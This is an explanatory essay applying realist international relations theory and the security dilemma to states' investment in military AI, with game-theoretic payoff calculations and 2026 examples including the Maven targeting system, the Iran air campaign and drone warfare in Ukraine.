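# Why states invest in military AI: realism, the security dilemma and the fear of falling behind

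## What realism assumes and what military AI includes

Military AI is the use of artificial intelligence by armed forces and military intelligence services, for any purpose from sorting photographs to guiding weapons. Many of the governments that invest in it also warn of accidents, miscalculation, unintended escalation and machines acting outside human control. The best-known explanation of why they invest anyway comes from realism, a family of theories of international relations. Realists explain what states do by the distribution of power among them and by their need for security in a world with no government above them.

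The United States displayed both attitudes in 2026. In January, the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense, told its commanders in an AI strategy that military AI is a race and that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is the fit between what an AI system does and what people want from it. In June, President Trump signed a memorandum calling for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". Kane and Chaudhry (2026) observe in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that he also ordered new models into service within a month, but did not assign or fund any office to check them.

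On 19 November, Trump met Chinese President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. The two agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports, citing the Chinese state news agency, that Xi wanted the two countries to work together to keep AI under human control. Bessent added that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy, which would continue. Three days before the meeting, the US government had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

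Other governments feel the same pressure. At a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed a non-binding declaration of 20 principles, and the United States and China were not among them, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called the situation a "prisoner's dilemma". In game theory, this means that each side does better by refusing restraint, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both showed restraint than if neither did.

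### What counts as military AI

Most military uses of AI are less dramatic than the autonomous weapons that public debate tends to focus on, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone has switched them on. The Department of War's seven leading projects for 2026 include combat simulation, software agents for planning campaigns, a faster way to turn intelligence into new weapons, chatbots for three million military and civilian staff, and tools to automate office work.

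The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon, covers a good part of that range. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how it works. The system combines data from satellites, drones, radar and other sources on one map. In 2024 the US command for the Middle East fed it data from 179 sources. Computer-vision models search the images and draw a yellow box around anything that looks like a target, and a human analyst confirms or rejects the label. The software then ranks the aircraft or missiles that could reach the target by time, distance and fuel. An officer can order the strike and watch the result on the same screen. Since late 2024 Maven has also included large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which answer questions in plain English, look for patterns across thousands of detections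 and suggest courses of action.

US forces used Maven heavily in the air campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, it helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have struck before they had it. Pentagon officials quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, put the total at 13,000 targets in 38 days. The savings in labour may matter as much as the speed. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. These figures measure output and do not show whether the targets were the right ones. All the US combatant commands now use Maven, as Croxton (2026) reports in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app*, and they also use it for supply chains, readiness and budgeting.

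Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, conceded in Breaking Defense's *'Insatiable appetite' for AI* that machines, like humans, make mistakes, and said his great worry was avoiding them in operational decisions. In GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), the journalist Katrina Manson described an army targeter who began as a sceptic and ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept" with little idea why the machine had flagged each target. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, found no evidence that Maven's early use in targeting had reduced harm to civilians.

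On the first day of the Iran campaign, a US missile hit a girls' school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. How far AI contributed is unclear. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a preliminary military assessment that US maps still showed the building as part of a military base, and that the building had been put on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was the more likely cause. The Pentagon did not slow down, and has asked for $2.3 billion in its 2027 budget for Maven and a companion system.

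Evidence that states want military AI does not show that they want general AI. A handful of companies are trying to build general AI, meaning systems that equal or surpass people at nearly all intellectual work. A program that finds vehicles in drone footage is narrow, in that it does one task and stays as it was when the army tested it. Its owner can want it simply because it finds vehicles. Someone who wants to reach general AI first usually hopes for much more, a lead that rivals might never close.

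In practice the line blurs because armies now buy general-purpose models off the shelf. Anthropic built Claude for the commercial market, and it powered Maven's language functions in the Iran campaign. A dispute over the company's limits on military use later led the Pentagon to turn to other suppliers. The Department of War wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release. The Trump administration also blurs the line in speech, since its preferred name for AI of any kind is "super intelligence".

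### The realist assumptions

Realists begin from anarchy, by which they mean the absence of an authority above states that can protect them or enforce their agreements. Oxford University Press, in a student guide to the theory, warns against reading the word as "chaos". Anarchic relations can be orderly for decades, but states have no higher authority to turn to when a promise is broken. For example, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor or enforce the Shenzhen understanding. Even if they wrote down rules, no court or police force could make either of them comply.

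Self-help follows from anarchy. Each state is responsible for its own survival, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* puts it. Allies may help, but they have their own interests and can change their minds. Realists therefore think that a government that gives up a useful weapon can rarely count on others to defend it against a neighbour that kept its own.

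Realists assume that every great power has some capacity to attack the others. Software like Maven adds to that capacity by letting a country use the missiles and aircraft it already has against more targets in a day.

States also cannot be certain what other states intend, even when none of them is hostile. A government may correctly believe that its rival wants only to be left alone, yet be unable to prove it or to count on it still being true in ten years. Preparations for defence can look like preparations for attack, which is one source of the security dilemma, in which the steps that make one state safer make others less safe.

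Realists assume that survival is a state's first aim, because a conquered state cannot pursue any others. States may also want wealth, prestige or the spread of an ideology, but realists claim that a government will not knowingly risk the country's existence for them. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer adds that states are rational, meaning roughly that they choose means suited to their ends. Most versions of the theory also treat each state as a single actor with a single will, which is a simplification.

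Together, these assumptions imply that states will compete even if none of them is aggressive. Waltz (1988), in *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory*, argues that states that seek only their own safety will still grow suspicious of each other and arm. Mearsheimer writes more bluntly, in a 2026 article summarised in India's World's *The Iron Cage of International Anarchy*, that states in anarchy "have no choice but to compete".

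### Three kinds of realist

Hans Morgenthau, who introduced realism as an approach to international relations in the 1940s, attributed conflict largely to human nature, a view now called classical realism. He recognized that competition for scarce goods with no arbiter would produce a struggle for power even among well-meaning people. But he repeatedly emphasized the *animus dominandi*, a human desire to dominate, and he treated power as an end in itself. A classical realist would not be surprised that the phrase "Military AI Dominance" appears throughout the Department of War's strategy, and would not look for a particular threat to explain it.

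Kenneth Waltz traced competition between states to the structure of the international system rather than to human nature, and treated power as a means to security. He argued that too little power invites attack, while too much frightens other states into arming and joining forces. Sensible leaders therefore want "an appropriate amount". The core of defensive realism is that states seek enough power to be secure, and that restraint is sometimes the best way to achieve security. On this view, a state should want enough military AI to deter its rivals, and should worry about how they would respond if it sought supremacy.

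Mearsheimer agrees with Waltz that the structure of the international system makes states compete, but rejects his view that they stop seeking power once they have enough to be secure. In offensive realism, great powers seek as much relative power as they can get because they can never be sure how much is enough. Their ultimate goal is to be the only great power in their region, but they expand only when they see an opening and the gains outweigh the costs. Applied to AI, the theory predicts that a leading state will try to extend its lead, and will treat a comfortable lead as a reason to keep going.

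Waltz and Mearsheimer start from nearly the same assumptions but disagree on this basic point. In *Mearsheimer's World*, a review of Mearsheimer's main book, the political scientist Glenn Snyder (2002) argues that aggressive behaviour does not follow from the listed assumptions. It also requires an assumption Mearsheimer leaves unstated, that great powers value security very highly, much more than Waltz's states do. If Snyder is right, and the argument looks sound, anarchy gives states a reason to compete in military AI but does not determine how hard they will compete or where they will stop.

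All three differ from realism in the everyday sense. The Department of War's strategy has a passage headed "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", which calls for AI models without ideological "tuning" and without suppliers' restrictions on lawful military use. Nothing in Waltz's theory supports this procurement policy, and a good deal in it concerns the dangers of excessive strength.

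### What a good explanation has to explain

"Why do states invest in military AI?" is really four questions, and an answer to one can fail badly on another.

1. Why do they invest at all?
2. Why are they doing it now?
3. Why do they go ahead despite risks that they themselves describe?
4. Why do some invest far more than others?

Realism is best suited to explaining why states invest in military AI at all. In this view, states buy the technology because their rivals might gain from it and no one else will protect them.

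The timing of this investment is harder for a realist to explain. Anarchy is as old as states are, so it cannot by itself account for a change, and a realist has to identify something else that did change. Mearsheimer (2025), in *War and International Politics*, points to the distribution of power, arguing that the period of a single superpower has ended and that security competition among the United States, China and Russia has returned. The Department of War described the race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation", which would mean that the technology triggered the race against the background of a standing rivalry.

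To explain why states accept known risks, realists must also claim that governments fear falling behind more than they fear malfunction. The Department of War made this judgement in January, but its published strategy contains no estimate of either danger. Realists explain why some states spend more than others by looking at each state's position, rivals and means.

All of these answers look outside the state. Other explanations look inside it, at companies with products to sell, armed services protecting their budgets, and leaders who want to appear modern. Waltz compared a theory of the international system to a theory of markets, which explains the pressures on a firm without needing to describe who runs it. He argued that a theory of the international system explains why very different states behave alike, while a theory of domestic politics explains why states in similar positions behave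 differently. So if a one-party state and a democracy both invest heavily in military AI, outside pressure is a plausible cause. If two neighbours face the same threat and only one invests, the reason is probably domestic.

The two accounts can be difficult to tell apart in practice, partly because a foreign threat is a good argument for a budget whatever the real motive. For example, James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, linked the spread of Maven to the Iran war. He said in September that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026, before the campaign began, "and now we're up to over 100,000". But CSIS puts the number of users at just over 20,000 in May 2025, so it had already more than doubled in the eight months before January, and it roughly doubled again in the eight months after. The war may have sustained this growth but cannot have started it. Rivalry with China, Palantir's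 salesmanship and officers' liking for a tool that saves them work are all consistent with the earlier rise.

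## How the security dilemma turns defensive arming into competition

Realists use the security dilemma to explain how two states that want only to keep what they have can end up arming against each other. If they are right, a government's spending on military AI is weak evidence of its intentions, because a government planning a war and a frightened one could have much the same budget.

### From fear to false confirmation

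The political scientist John Herz, who coined the term "security dilemma", argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that groups living side by side with no authority over them have to worry about being attacked, dominated or annihilated. To escape the power of others, they acquire more of their own. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody can ever feel entirely safe, they all keep accumulating power. Herz wrote when two blocs had just begun to face each other with atomic bombs, but he saw their confrontation as the extreme form of a very old predicament.

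Fear does harm largely because states have few ways to protect themselves without threatening others. Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, contrasts them with householders, who can bar their windows or move to a safer neighbourhood without troubling anyone but criminals. Britain, for example, depended on seaborne trade and needed a navy that could keep the shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough for that could also raid other countries' coasts, cut off their trade and isolate their colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, objected that German naval superiority would let the German army conquer Britain, while no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis calls this half correct, because the German fleet was aimed at Britain, but the British overlooked how vulnerable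 German trade and colonies already were to their own navy.

The rival then has to decide what the new weapons are for. Booth and Wheeler (2008), in *Rethinking the Security Dilemma*, give two reasons why it can never be sure. The first is that weapons are ambiguous, since even a shield helps an attacker who also carries a sword. Russian and Chinese planners have viewed American missile defences as a shield that could one day protect the United States while it struck first. Software that finds an invader's tanks can presumably also find a neighbour's tanks in their depots. The second is that no government can fully know what another country's leaders are thinking, because those leaders keep secrets and sometimes deceive.

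The British historian Herbert Butterfield reached much the same idea as Herz at about the same time, but emphasized this failure of imagination. In his 1951 book *History and Human Relations*, he argued that people cannot enter into the counter-fear of others, which he called the "irreducible dilemma". Each side feels its own fear vividly and knows that its intentions are harmless, so it cannot see why anyone should fear it. In an earlier lecture, *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* (1950), Butterfield argued that people at war see only the enemy's sins. Long afterwards, historians often find a predicament in which both sides were partly right and fear had put them at cross-purposes.

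Butterfield saw no prospect of leaders and diplomats overcoming their mutual suspicion, according to *'To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place'* (2008), an article on Herz. He thought that international conferences would only move the tragedy elsewhere, according to QOSHE's *Butterfield and the Tragedy of Politics* (2026).

Once the rival has guessed the other state's intentions, it must respond. Arming against a state that meant no harm may create hostility that neither side wanted, while reassuring a state that did mean harm exposes the rival to coercion. Governments usually choose to arm, because they expect to survive a needless arms programme and are less sure of surviving misplaced trust.

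The most damaging mistake happens when the first state sees its rival arming. Jervis describes a government that knows its own weapons are defensive, assumes that everyone else knows it too, and concludes that only an aggressor would object to them. His example comes from the US Senate's 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty. Senator Tom Connally asked whether a nation that was not planning an attack had any reason to fear the treaty. Secretary of State Dean Acheson said that it had none, and that any nation that felt targeted should remember the Biblical warning that the guilty flee when no man pursues. Connally compared the treaty to a law against burglary, which worries only burglars, and by this reasoning a Soviet protest was an admission of aggressive intent.

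A government that reasons like this also thinks that arms have no drawback except their price. When in doubt, it buys more to be safe, and its rival then has to interpret the new purchases.

### How much trust restraint requires

Jervis analysed the choice between arming and restraint with two games, one of which is the stag hunt, taken from a story of Rousseau's. A group of hunters can trap a stag and eat well if all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Although every hunter prefers stag to rabbit, each will chase the rabbit if he thinks another is about to, perhaps because that hunter is impulsive, has misunderstood the plan, or doubts a third. For states, the stag is mutual restraint, which is the best outcome. The next best is to be armed while the rival is not, followed by both being armed. The worst is to be unarmed while the rival is armed.

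Jervis only ranked these outcomes. Putting illustrative numbers on them makes it possible to calculate how much trust restraint requires.

| What happens | Stag hunt | Stag hunt with a worse penalty for misplaced trust | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both states restrain themselves | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| This state arms alone | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Both states arm | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| This state restrains itself alone | 0 | −4 | 0 |
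| Chance of rival's restraint needed | 2/3 | 6/7 | No chance is high enough |

Let *p* be the probability that the rival will restrain itself. In the ordinary stag hunt, restraint yields 4 if the rival also holds back and 0 if it arms, so its average value is 4*p*. Arming yields 3 if the rival holds back and 2 if it arms, so its average value is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Restraint is at least as good as arming when 4*p* ≥ 2 + *p*, or *p* ≥ 2/3. A state that thinks its rival is only slightly more likely than not to hold back will therefore arm, even though both states would prefer mutual restraint.

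Now suppose that being caught unarmed is much worse, so that restraining alone has a payoff of −4. The expected payoff from restraint is then 4*p* − 4(1 − *p*), and the probability of rival restraint needed to justify it rises to 6/7, about 86 per cent. A government that sees a 75 per cent chance that its rival will hold back would restrain itself in the first case and arm in the second, even though its goals and its opinion of the rival are the same in both.

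Jervis thought this fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. It was central to the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive a temporary Soviet lead, while supporters believed catastrophe was almost certain if the Russians got the bomb first. Geography can matter as much as weapons. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain could wait behind the Channel until an aggressor had shown its intentions, while Austria, surrounded by strong powers, could not. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding how to respond.

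In the prisoner's dilemma, arming alone is a state's best outcome. If its payoff is raised to 5 and the others stay as in the ordinary stag hunt, the expected payoff from arming is 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*. This is more than the 4*p* expected from restraint at every value of *p*. Even a state certain that its rival will hold back does better by arming, at least if they play only once.

The Dutch defence minister made a strong claim when he called military AI a prisoner's dilemma. He implied that each power would rather have the technology alone than have everyone hold back. If the great powers are instead in a stag hunt, they would prefer mutual restraint and only need to trust each other to hold back. Outsiders may find it hard to tell which game the powers are in, since states that lack trust will arm in both.

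Governments sometimes rank outcomes like this, though not always completely. In a 1903 memo, the British army compared the options for railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, it would gain a defensive advantage. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, they would have wasted a good deal of money, but Britain would be no worse off than before. The army therefore favoured building. As Jervis notes, the memo did not mention the possibility that neither side would build, which biased the whole analysis.

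Jervis identified three ways to make cooperation likelier:

1. Make restraint more attractive, by raising the gains from mutual restraint or by reducing the damage to a state that is cheated.
2. Make arming less attractive, by reducing the gains from exploiting a restrained rival or by raising the costs of mutual arming.
3. Raise each side's expectation that the other will cooperate.

In the ordinary stag hunt above, shifting any one of the four payoffs one point in favor of cooperation lowers the required probability from 2/3 to 1/2. The third method raises *p* without changing this threshold.

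Making mutual arming worse for both sides helps only up to a point. If both come to see it as the worst outcome, but each would still like to exploit the other's restraint, they are in the game called Chicken. Each then tries to convince the other that it will never back down, so the situation is little better than before.

Repetition can make restraint rational in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state restrains itself until the other arms, then arms permanently. Arming now brings 5 once and 2 in every later round, while restraint brings 4 each time. Restraint is at least as good as arming if the chance of another round is always at least 1/3. But this assumes that each side notices cheating at once and can survive it.

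### Spirals and deterrence

Jervis called the escalation of mutual fear the spiral model, and he contrasted it with the deterrence model, in which the danger comes from looking weak to a rival that wants to expand. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a 2017 course handout, compares the two. In a spiral, a government threatens its rival to make it behave better, but the rival becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The government decides that its first threat was too mild and makes a bigger one. In the deterrence model, a government makes a concession to satisfy its rival, who concludes that threats work and demands more. When the government finally stands firm, the rival does not believe it and goes too far. Conciliation suits the spiral model and firmness suits the deterrence model, but either policy can cause a war if the government has picked the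 wrong model.

The same evidence fits both the spiral model and the deterrence model. If a state expands its forces and its rival does the same a year later, a believer in the spiral model sees a frightened country responding to a threat, while a believer in deterrence sees an ambitious country that needs a firmer warning. If the state then pauses and the rival keeps building, the first will say that trust takes time and the second that weakness invites aggression.

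Jervis gives examples of both errors. British leaders in the 1930s treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War, and their policy "helped destroy Europe". American officers in the 1950s disagreed over whether the Soviet Union wanted to conquer the world or merely to expand. Less than twenty years later, 36 per cent of officers considered its motives mainly defensive. Soviet nuclear forces had grown enormously in the meantime, so Soviet weapons cannot have reassured them.

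The handout advises firmness when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, because such a state is only testing whether anyone has noticed. This advice is sensible, but following it requires knowing whether the other state is an aggressor, which the evidence does not settle.

Spirals may not require anyone to make a mistake. In another set of notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, the term "spiral model" applies only to conflicts fed by misperception, while "tragic" spirals, which come from security competition, are a separate category. In *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997), the political scientist Charles Glaser complained that Jervis had never adequately explained how rational states could spiral. If greedy states and frightened states both arm, seeing a rival arm gives no information about which kind it is, so becoming more suspicious would be a logical error.

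Glaser found the missing step in work by Andrew Kydd. A spiral can start between rational states as long as each thinks that the other might already feel safe. For example, say that a government believes there is a 25 per cent chance that its rival is greedy, and that a greedy rival would certainly arm. What it should conclude when the rival does arm depends on what it thinks a peaceful rival would have done:

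- If a peaceful rival would also certainly have armed, out of fear, the estimate stays at 25 per cent.
- If a peaceful rival would have been frightened enough to arm only half the time, the estimate rises to 40 per cent.
- If a peaceful rival would have had nothing to fear, as Acheson believed, the estimate rises to 100 per cent.

The middle case involves no bias, but it can still end cooperation. Suppose a peaceful rival would keep an agreement to stop arming and a greedy one would break it. Before the purchase, the government is 75 per cent confident that an agreement would hold, which is above the 2/3 that the ordinary stag hunt requires. Afterwards it is 60 per cent confident, so it arms. Its rival, which may have been peaceful all along, then has reason to revise its own estimate.

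### Why it is costly to frighten a rival

None of this yet shows why a state should mind making its rival less secure, and a defence minister might even welcome it. Jervis argued that the rival will arm in return and cancel the first state's gains. Glaser pointed out that this shows only that the state ends up less safe than it was just after its build-up, not that it ends up less safe than before it started. The state might have spent money only to return to its original level of security.

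A build-up can waste money, but Glaser's main concern is that it can make a rival insecure and therefore harder to deter. A state that feels safe has little reason to seize a buffer zone or to weaken a neighbour before the neighbour grows stronger, but once frightened, it may see such moves as necessary for its protection and accept risks it would previously have refused. A build-up can frighten a rival by weakening its ability to defend itself and by persuading it that the arming state is greedy.

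The weapons themselves can also leave both sides worse off. Glaser (2024), in *Fear Factor*, gives the example of missiles with multiple warheads, which the United States and the Soviet Union both deployed in the second half of the Cold War. One such missile could threaten several of the other side's missiles in their silos. Each government ostensibly wanted more security, but America's land-based missiles became more vulnerable and relations deteriorated, which made the vulnerability seem even more dangerous. Glaser thinks both countries would have been safer if neither had deployed multiple-warhead missiles.

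Jervis's pure case assumes that both sides want only security, and critics have questioned how often that is true. Randall Schweller argues that when one state is greedy, there is no security dilemma, only an aggressor and its targets. Similarly, Booth and Wheeler say that once a government has decided that its rival is a definite threat, it faces a strategic challenge rather than a dilemma, though that decision may be mistaken.

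Glaser replies that many states are both greedy and insecure. He suggests that Russia may have wanted Ukraine regardless of what NATO did, and may also have felt threatened by NATO's expansion. A rival like this is the hardest to manage, because the forces needed to deter it also make it feel less secure, while restraint may tempt it to expand. He doubts that the West ever had a good way to prevent the invasion.

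In Glaser's 1997 analysis, a greedy rival may also lead a security-seeking state to want expansion, because weakening the rival would make the state safer. The state then has the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma, though it would have those of a stag hunt if the rival were not greedy.

### Whether the dilemma is always severe

Jervis and Glaser both hold that the severity of the dilemma varies even though anarchy is constant. It depends largely on the offence-defence balance, which is how easy it is to attack successfully compared with defending, and on distinguishability, which is whether others can tell weapons and postures meant for defence from those meant for attack. When others can tell the difference, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours.

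The offence-defence balance affects how far an arms competition will go. Suppose one side spends $100 million on forces that could attack. If defence is cheap, its rival might offset this with $50 million, the first side might answer with $25 million, and the exchange would end after about $200 million in total spending. If offsetting each dollar costs $1.20, the responses rise to $120 million, then $144 million, and keep growing until one side runs short of money.

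The offence-defence balance also affects whether states attack first. Before 1914, most European leaders expected the next war to be short and to favour the attacker, as Bismarck's wars had. They secured allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, when the crisis came, felt strong pressure to move before the enemy did. At sea, by contrast, everyone knew that mines, submarines and coastal fortifications made attack very difficult, so the navies prepared to defend. This is good evidence for Jervis, because the same governments faced the same anarchy at the same time, so anarchy alone cannot explain the difference. Leaders also acted on what they believed about the balance, and on land they were wrong, because trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage.

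The political scientist Sebastian Rosato rejects this view. In *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* (2026), he argues that great powers always face the security dilemma, that no favourable balance of weapons lets them escape it, and that it almost always makes them compete for the means to security. He bases this on the logic of structural realism, the branch of the theory to which Waltz and Mearsheimer belong, and on the history of the great powers from 1871 to 1990.

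The naval case shows why the argument is hard to settle. The fleets were cautious when war broke out, as Jervis says, but Britain and Germany had spent the previous decade in an expensive competition to build them. The evidence from the 1970s is also mixed. Glaser points to the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, in which the superpowers gave up most missile defences so that each could still retaliate after a nuclear attack. Rosato could reply that they kept adding warheads to their missiles.

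Part of the disagreement is about what needs explaining. Rosato accepts that the intensity of great power competition varies. He is more convincing on whether great powers compete at all, since periods without any military competition between them are hard to find. But a government deciding what to build needs to know how much competition to expect and whether its own choices can reduce it. Jervis and Glaser are more convincing on those questions, because anarchy is constant and so cannot explain why some rivalries are much worse than others.

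*Fear Factor* shows how much the severity of the security dilemma can vary within a single relationship. The Pacific Ocean makes it practically impossible for China and the United States to invade each other, and both can have nuclear forces that would survive an attack. Glaser therefore thinks the dilemma over their homelands is mild enough that they should have little trouble avoiding military competition. The dilemma is acute over Taiwan. China regards the island as part of its own territory, so even purely defensive weapons there look threatening, because they might encourage Taiwan to declare independence. Glaser adds that this is not strictly a security dilemma, since the two governments disagree about what the status quo should be. Neither better defences nor perfect knowledge of each other's intentions would remove that disagreement.

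## Why AI makes a rival's strength and intentions hard to judge

Jervis and Glaser argue that the security dilemma is more severe in some conditions than in others, which would mean that a new technology can ease it or make it worse. AI probably makes it worse in at least two ways: outsiders have trouble judging how good a country's military AI is and what it is for. AI may also leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis. It is much less clear whether AI makes attack easier, and the war in Ukraine offers evidence on both sides.

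### Strength that outsiders cannot count

States can use satellites to photograph a rival's missile silos but not its software. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) compares AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine rather than to a missile or a tank. AI systems are hard to count, and even military spending on them is hard to calculate. Two drones of the same model may differ greatly in what they can do without a pilot, and a software update can change those abilities overnight.

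Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, separates uncertainty about how armed forces will use AI from uncertainty about how powerful it will become. In the 1930s, the major powers knew roughly what aircraft, radar and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew for sure how armies would use them in battle until Germany overran Poland and France. Early in the Cold War, by contrast, the United States and the Soviet Union each worried that the other would build more powerful nuclear missiles.

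AI brings both kinds of uncertainty, because a rival might use ordinary AI in an unexpected way or build much better AI. Watching its military exercises helps mainly with predicting new uses, and watching its laboratories helps mainly with predicting technical advances. Meserole thought that AI progress was fairly predictable in the short run but not in the long run. He expected much from quantum computers and brain-like chips, but most of the progress since 2018 has come from language models running on more conventional hardware. This tends to support his view that long-range forecasts are unreliable.

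Governments can reduce some of this uncertainty by showing their capabilities. Meserole cites a test in which the Chinese navy displayed more than 50 drones. Wars elsewhere also reveal what weapons can do, but this information may not reassure anyone. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition by demonstrating and spreading new capabilities.

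Some capabilities also lose their value once a rival has seen them. A cyber weapon may depend on a zero day, a software flaw that the target does not know about. If the owner demonstrates the weapon, the target can fix the flaw. The owner therefore has good reason to keep the weapon secret, so the rival has to guess what the owner can do.

Fear makes governments even more secretive. Van Evera (1998) argues in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War* that states hide more of their plans and forces when conquest is easy, because a leaked secret could then lead to their destruction. If governments come to believe that AI favours attack, they will probably make their AI harder to observe, whether or not they are right.

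Trade gives each side some idea of what the other can do, because companies advertise and sell their best products. Meserole warned that strict export controls would remove this source of information. He preferred to restrict a few kinds of advanced hardware while leaving trade in AI applications relatively free. American chip controls may well slow China down, but by his reasoning, each government will know less about the other's AI as the two industries separate.

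### What the software is for

Even if a government knew exactly how good its rival's AI was, it would still have to work out what the AI was for. The chips in a data centre can train a model for offices or for an army, and often the same model can serve both. A country that sees its rival building data centres therefore cannot safely assume they are civilian.

Defensive and offensive uses of AI are just as hard to separate. A program that searches software for flaws can help defenders fix them and attackers exploit them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to defend against AI-enabled threats may also speed up offensive capabilities. A state could therefore increase what attackers can do even if its programme is meant only for defence.

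Jervis thought nuclear submarines were a better example. In the 1970s, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they were no use for hunting other submarines, so each superpower could build as many as it liked without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. A state could show restraint by not developing equipment for finding submarines.

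But Jervis saw two difficulties. A state might research submarine hunting just to learn whether its own submarines were safe, and the United States wanted anti-submarine forces anyway to protect shipping to Europe. AI makes both difficulties worse. A government can hardly defend itself against AI-enabled attacks without studying how to carry them out, and a rival would have trouble telling this research from preparation for an attack.

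### Jervis's four worlds

In 1978, Jervis combined distinguishability with the offence-defence balance to describe four possible worlds. The table below tentatively extends his scheme to military AI.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Others cannot tell defensive forces from offensive ones** | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same weapons as aggressors and may want to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. *Possible AI cases: cyber tools against weak defences, early drone swarms.* | The dilemma exists, but both sides can still be fairly secure. Most of history looks like this. *Possible AI case: short-range drones in Ukraine.* |
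| **Others can tell them apart** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Peaceful states can show restraint and get some warning. *Possible AI case: systems useful only for finding missile submarines.* | Doubly stable. Aggressors reveal themselves by what they buy. *No clear AI case.* |

Jervis thought that Europe could have been in the doubly stable world shortly before the First World War if its leaders had understood the weapons they already had. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) points out that even in that world, where defence has a clear advantage, greedy states buy defensive weapons just as peaceful ones do. A peaceful state then has to make large concessions to prove that it is different. Montgomery thinks states can reveal their motives safely only when others can tell offence from defence and neither has the advantage.

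Threats to nuclear forces show how AI could move a weapon from one of Jervis's categories to another. If AI could find submarines by sifting data from many sensors, a state might hope to destroy its rival's means of retaliation in a first strike. Jervis thought that if submarine hunting worked well, a peaceful state could at least signal its intentions by not doing it. But software that picks out a submarine from ocean noise may have a lot in common with software that tracks ships or whales. If so, a state could no longer signal peaceful intentions this way, and the case belongs in the doubly dangerous world.

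### The evidence from Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the best available evidence on drones, and it suggests that they mostly favour defence at the front. NPR's *Drones buzz overhead, troops hunker underground in Ukraine's hellish kill zone* (2026) describes a front line of more than 700 miles that has barely moved in four years. Drones attack almost anything that moves within 10 to 20 miles of the line on either side. One Ukrainian group took four hours to walk a kilometre. In many places, Ukraine has fewer than 10 soldiers per mile, and they serve mainly as spotters for drone operators further back. Military analysts attribute 80 per cent of casualties to drones, and neither army can gather a large ground force without coming under fire.

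Drones are also cheap. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that one Javelin anti-tank missile costs as much as 130 small attack drones. Even if only one drone in ten succeeds, the price of one missile buys 13 successful attacks.

But drones can help an attacker too. Ukraine retook 78 square miles in five days in February 2026, largely by expanding its drone operations, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Ukraine's Drone Innovation Reversed Russia's Momentum*. That gain is too small to show that conquest has become easy, since spread along the whole front it would be a strip less than 200 yards deep. The drones' longer reach may matter more, because they can now hit targets 30 to 100 kilometres behind Russian lines, forcing Russia to divert resources to protect its supplies.

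The balance between the two armies has also shifted back and forth. CEPA, a Washington think tank, reported early in 2026 that Russia had narrowed Ukraine's original lead during 2025 by accepting heavy infantry losses and moving its artillery, air defences and command posts further back. By mid-2026, the Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* reported a significant shift towards Ukraine. A foreign government that judged either army by the previous year's fighting could be badly wrong.

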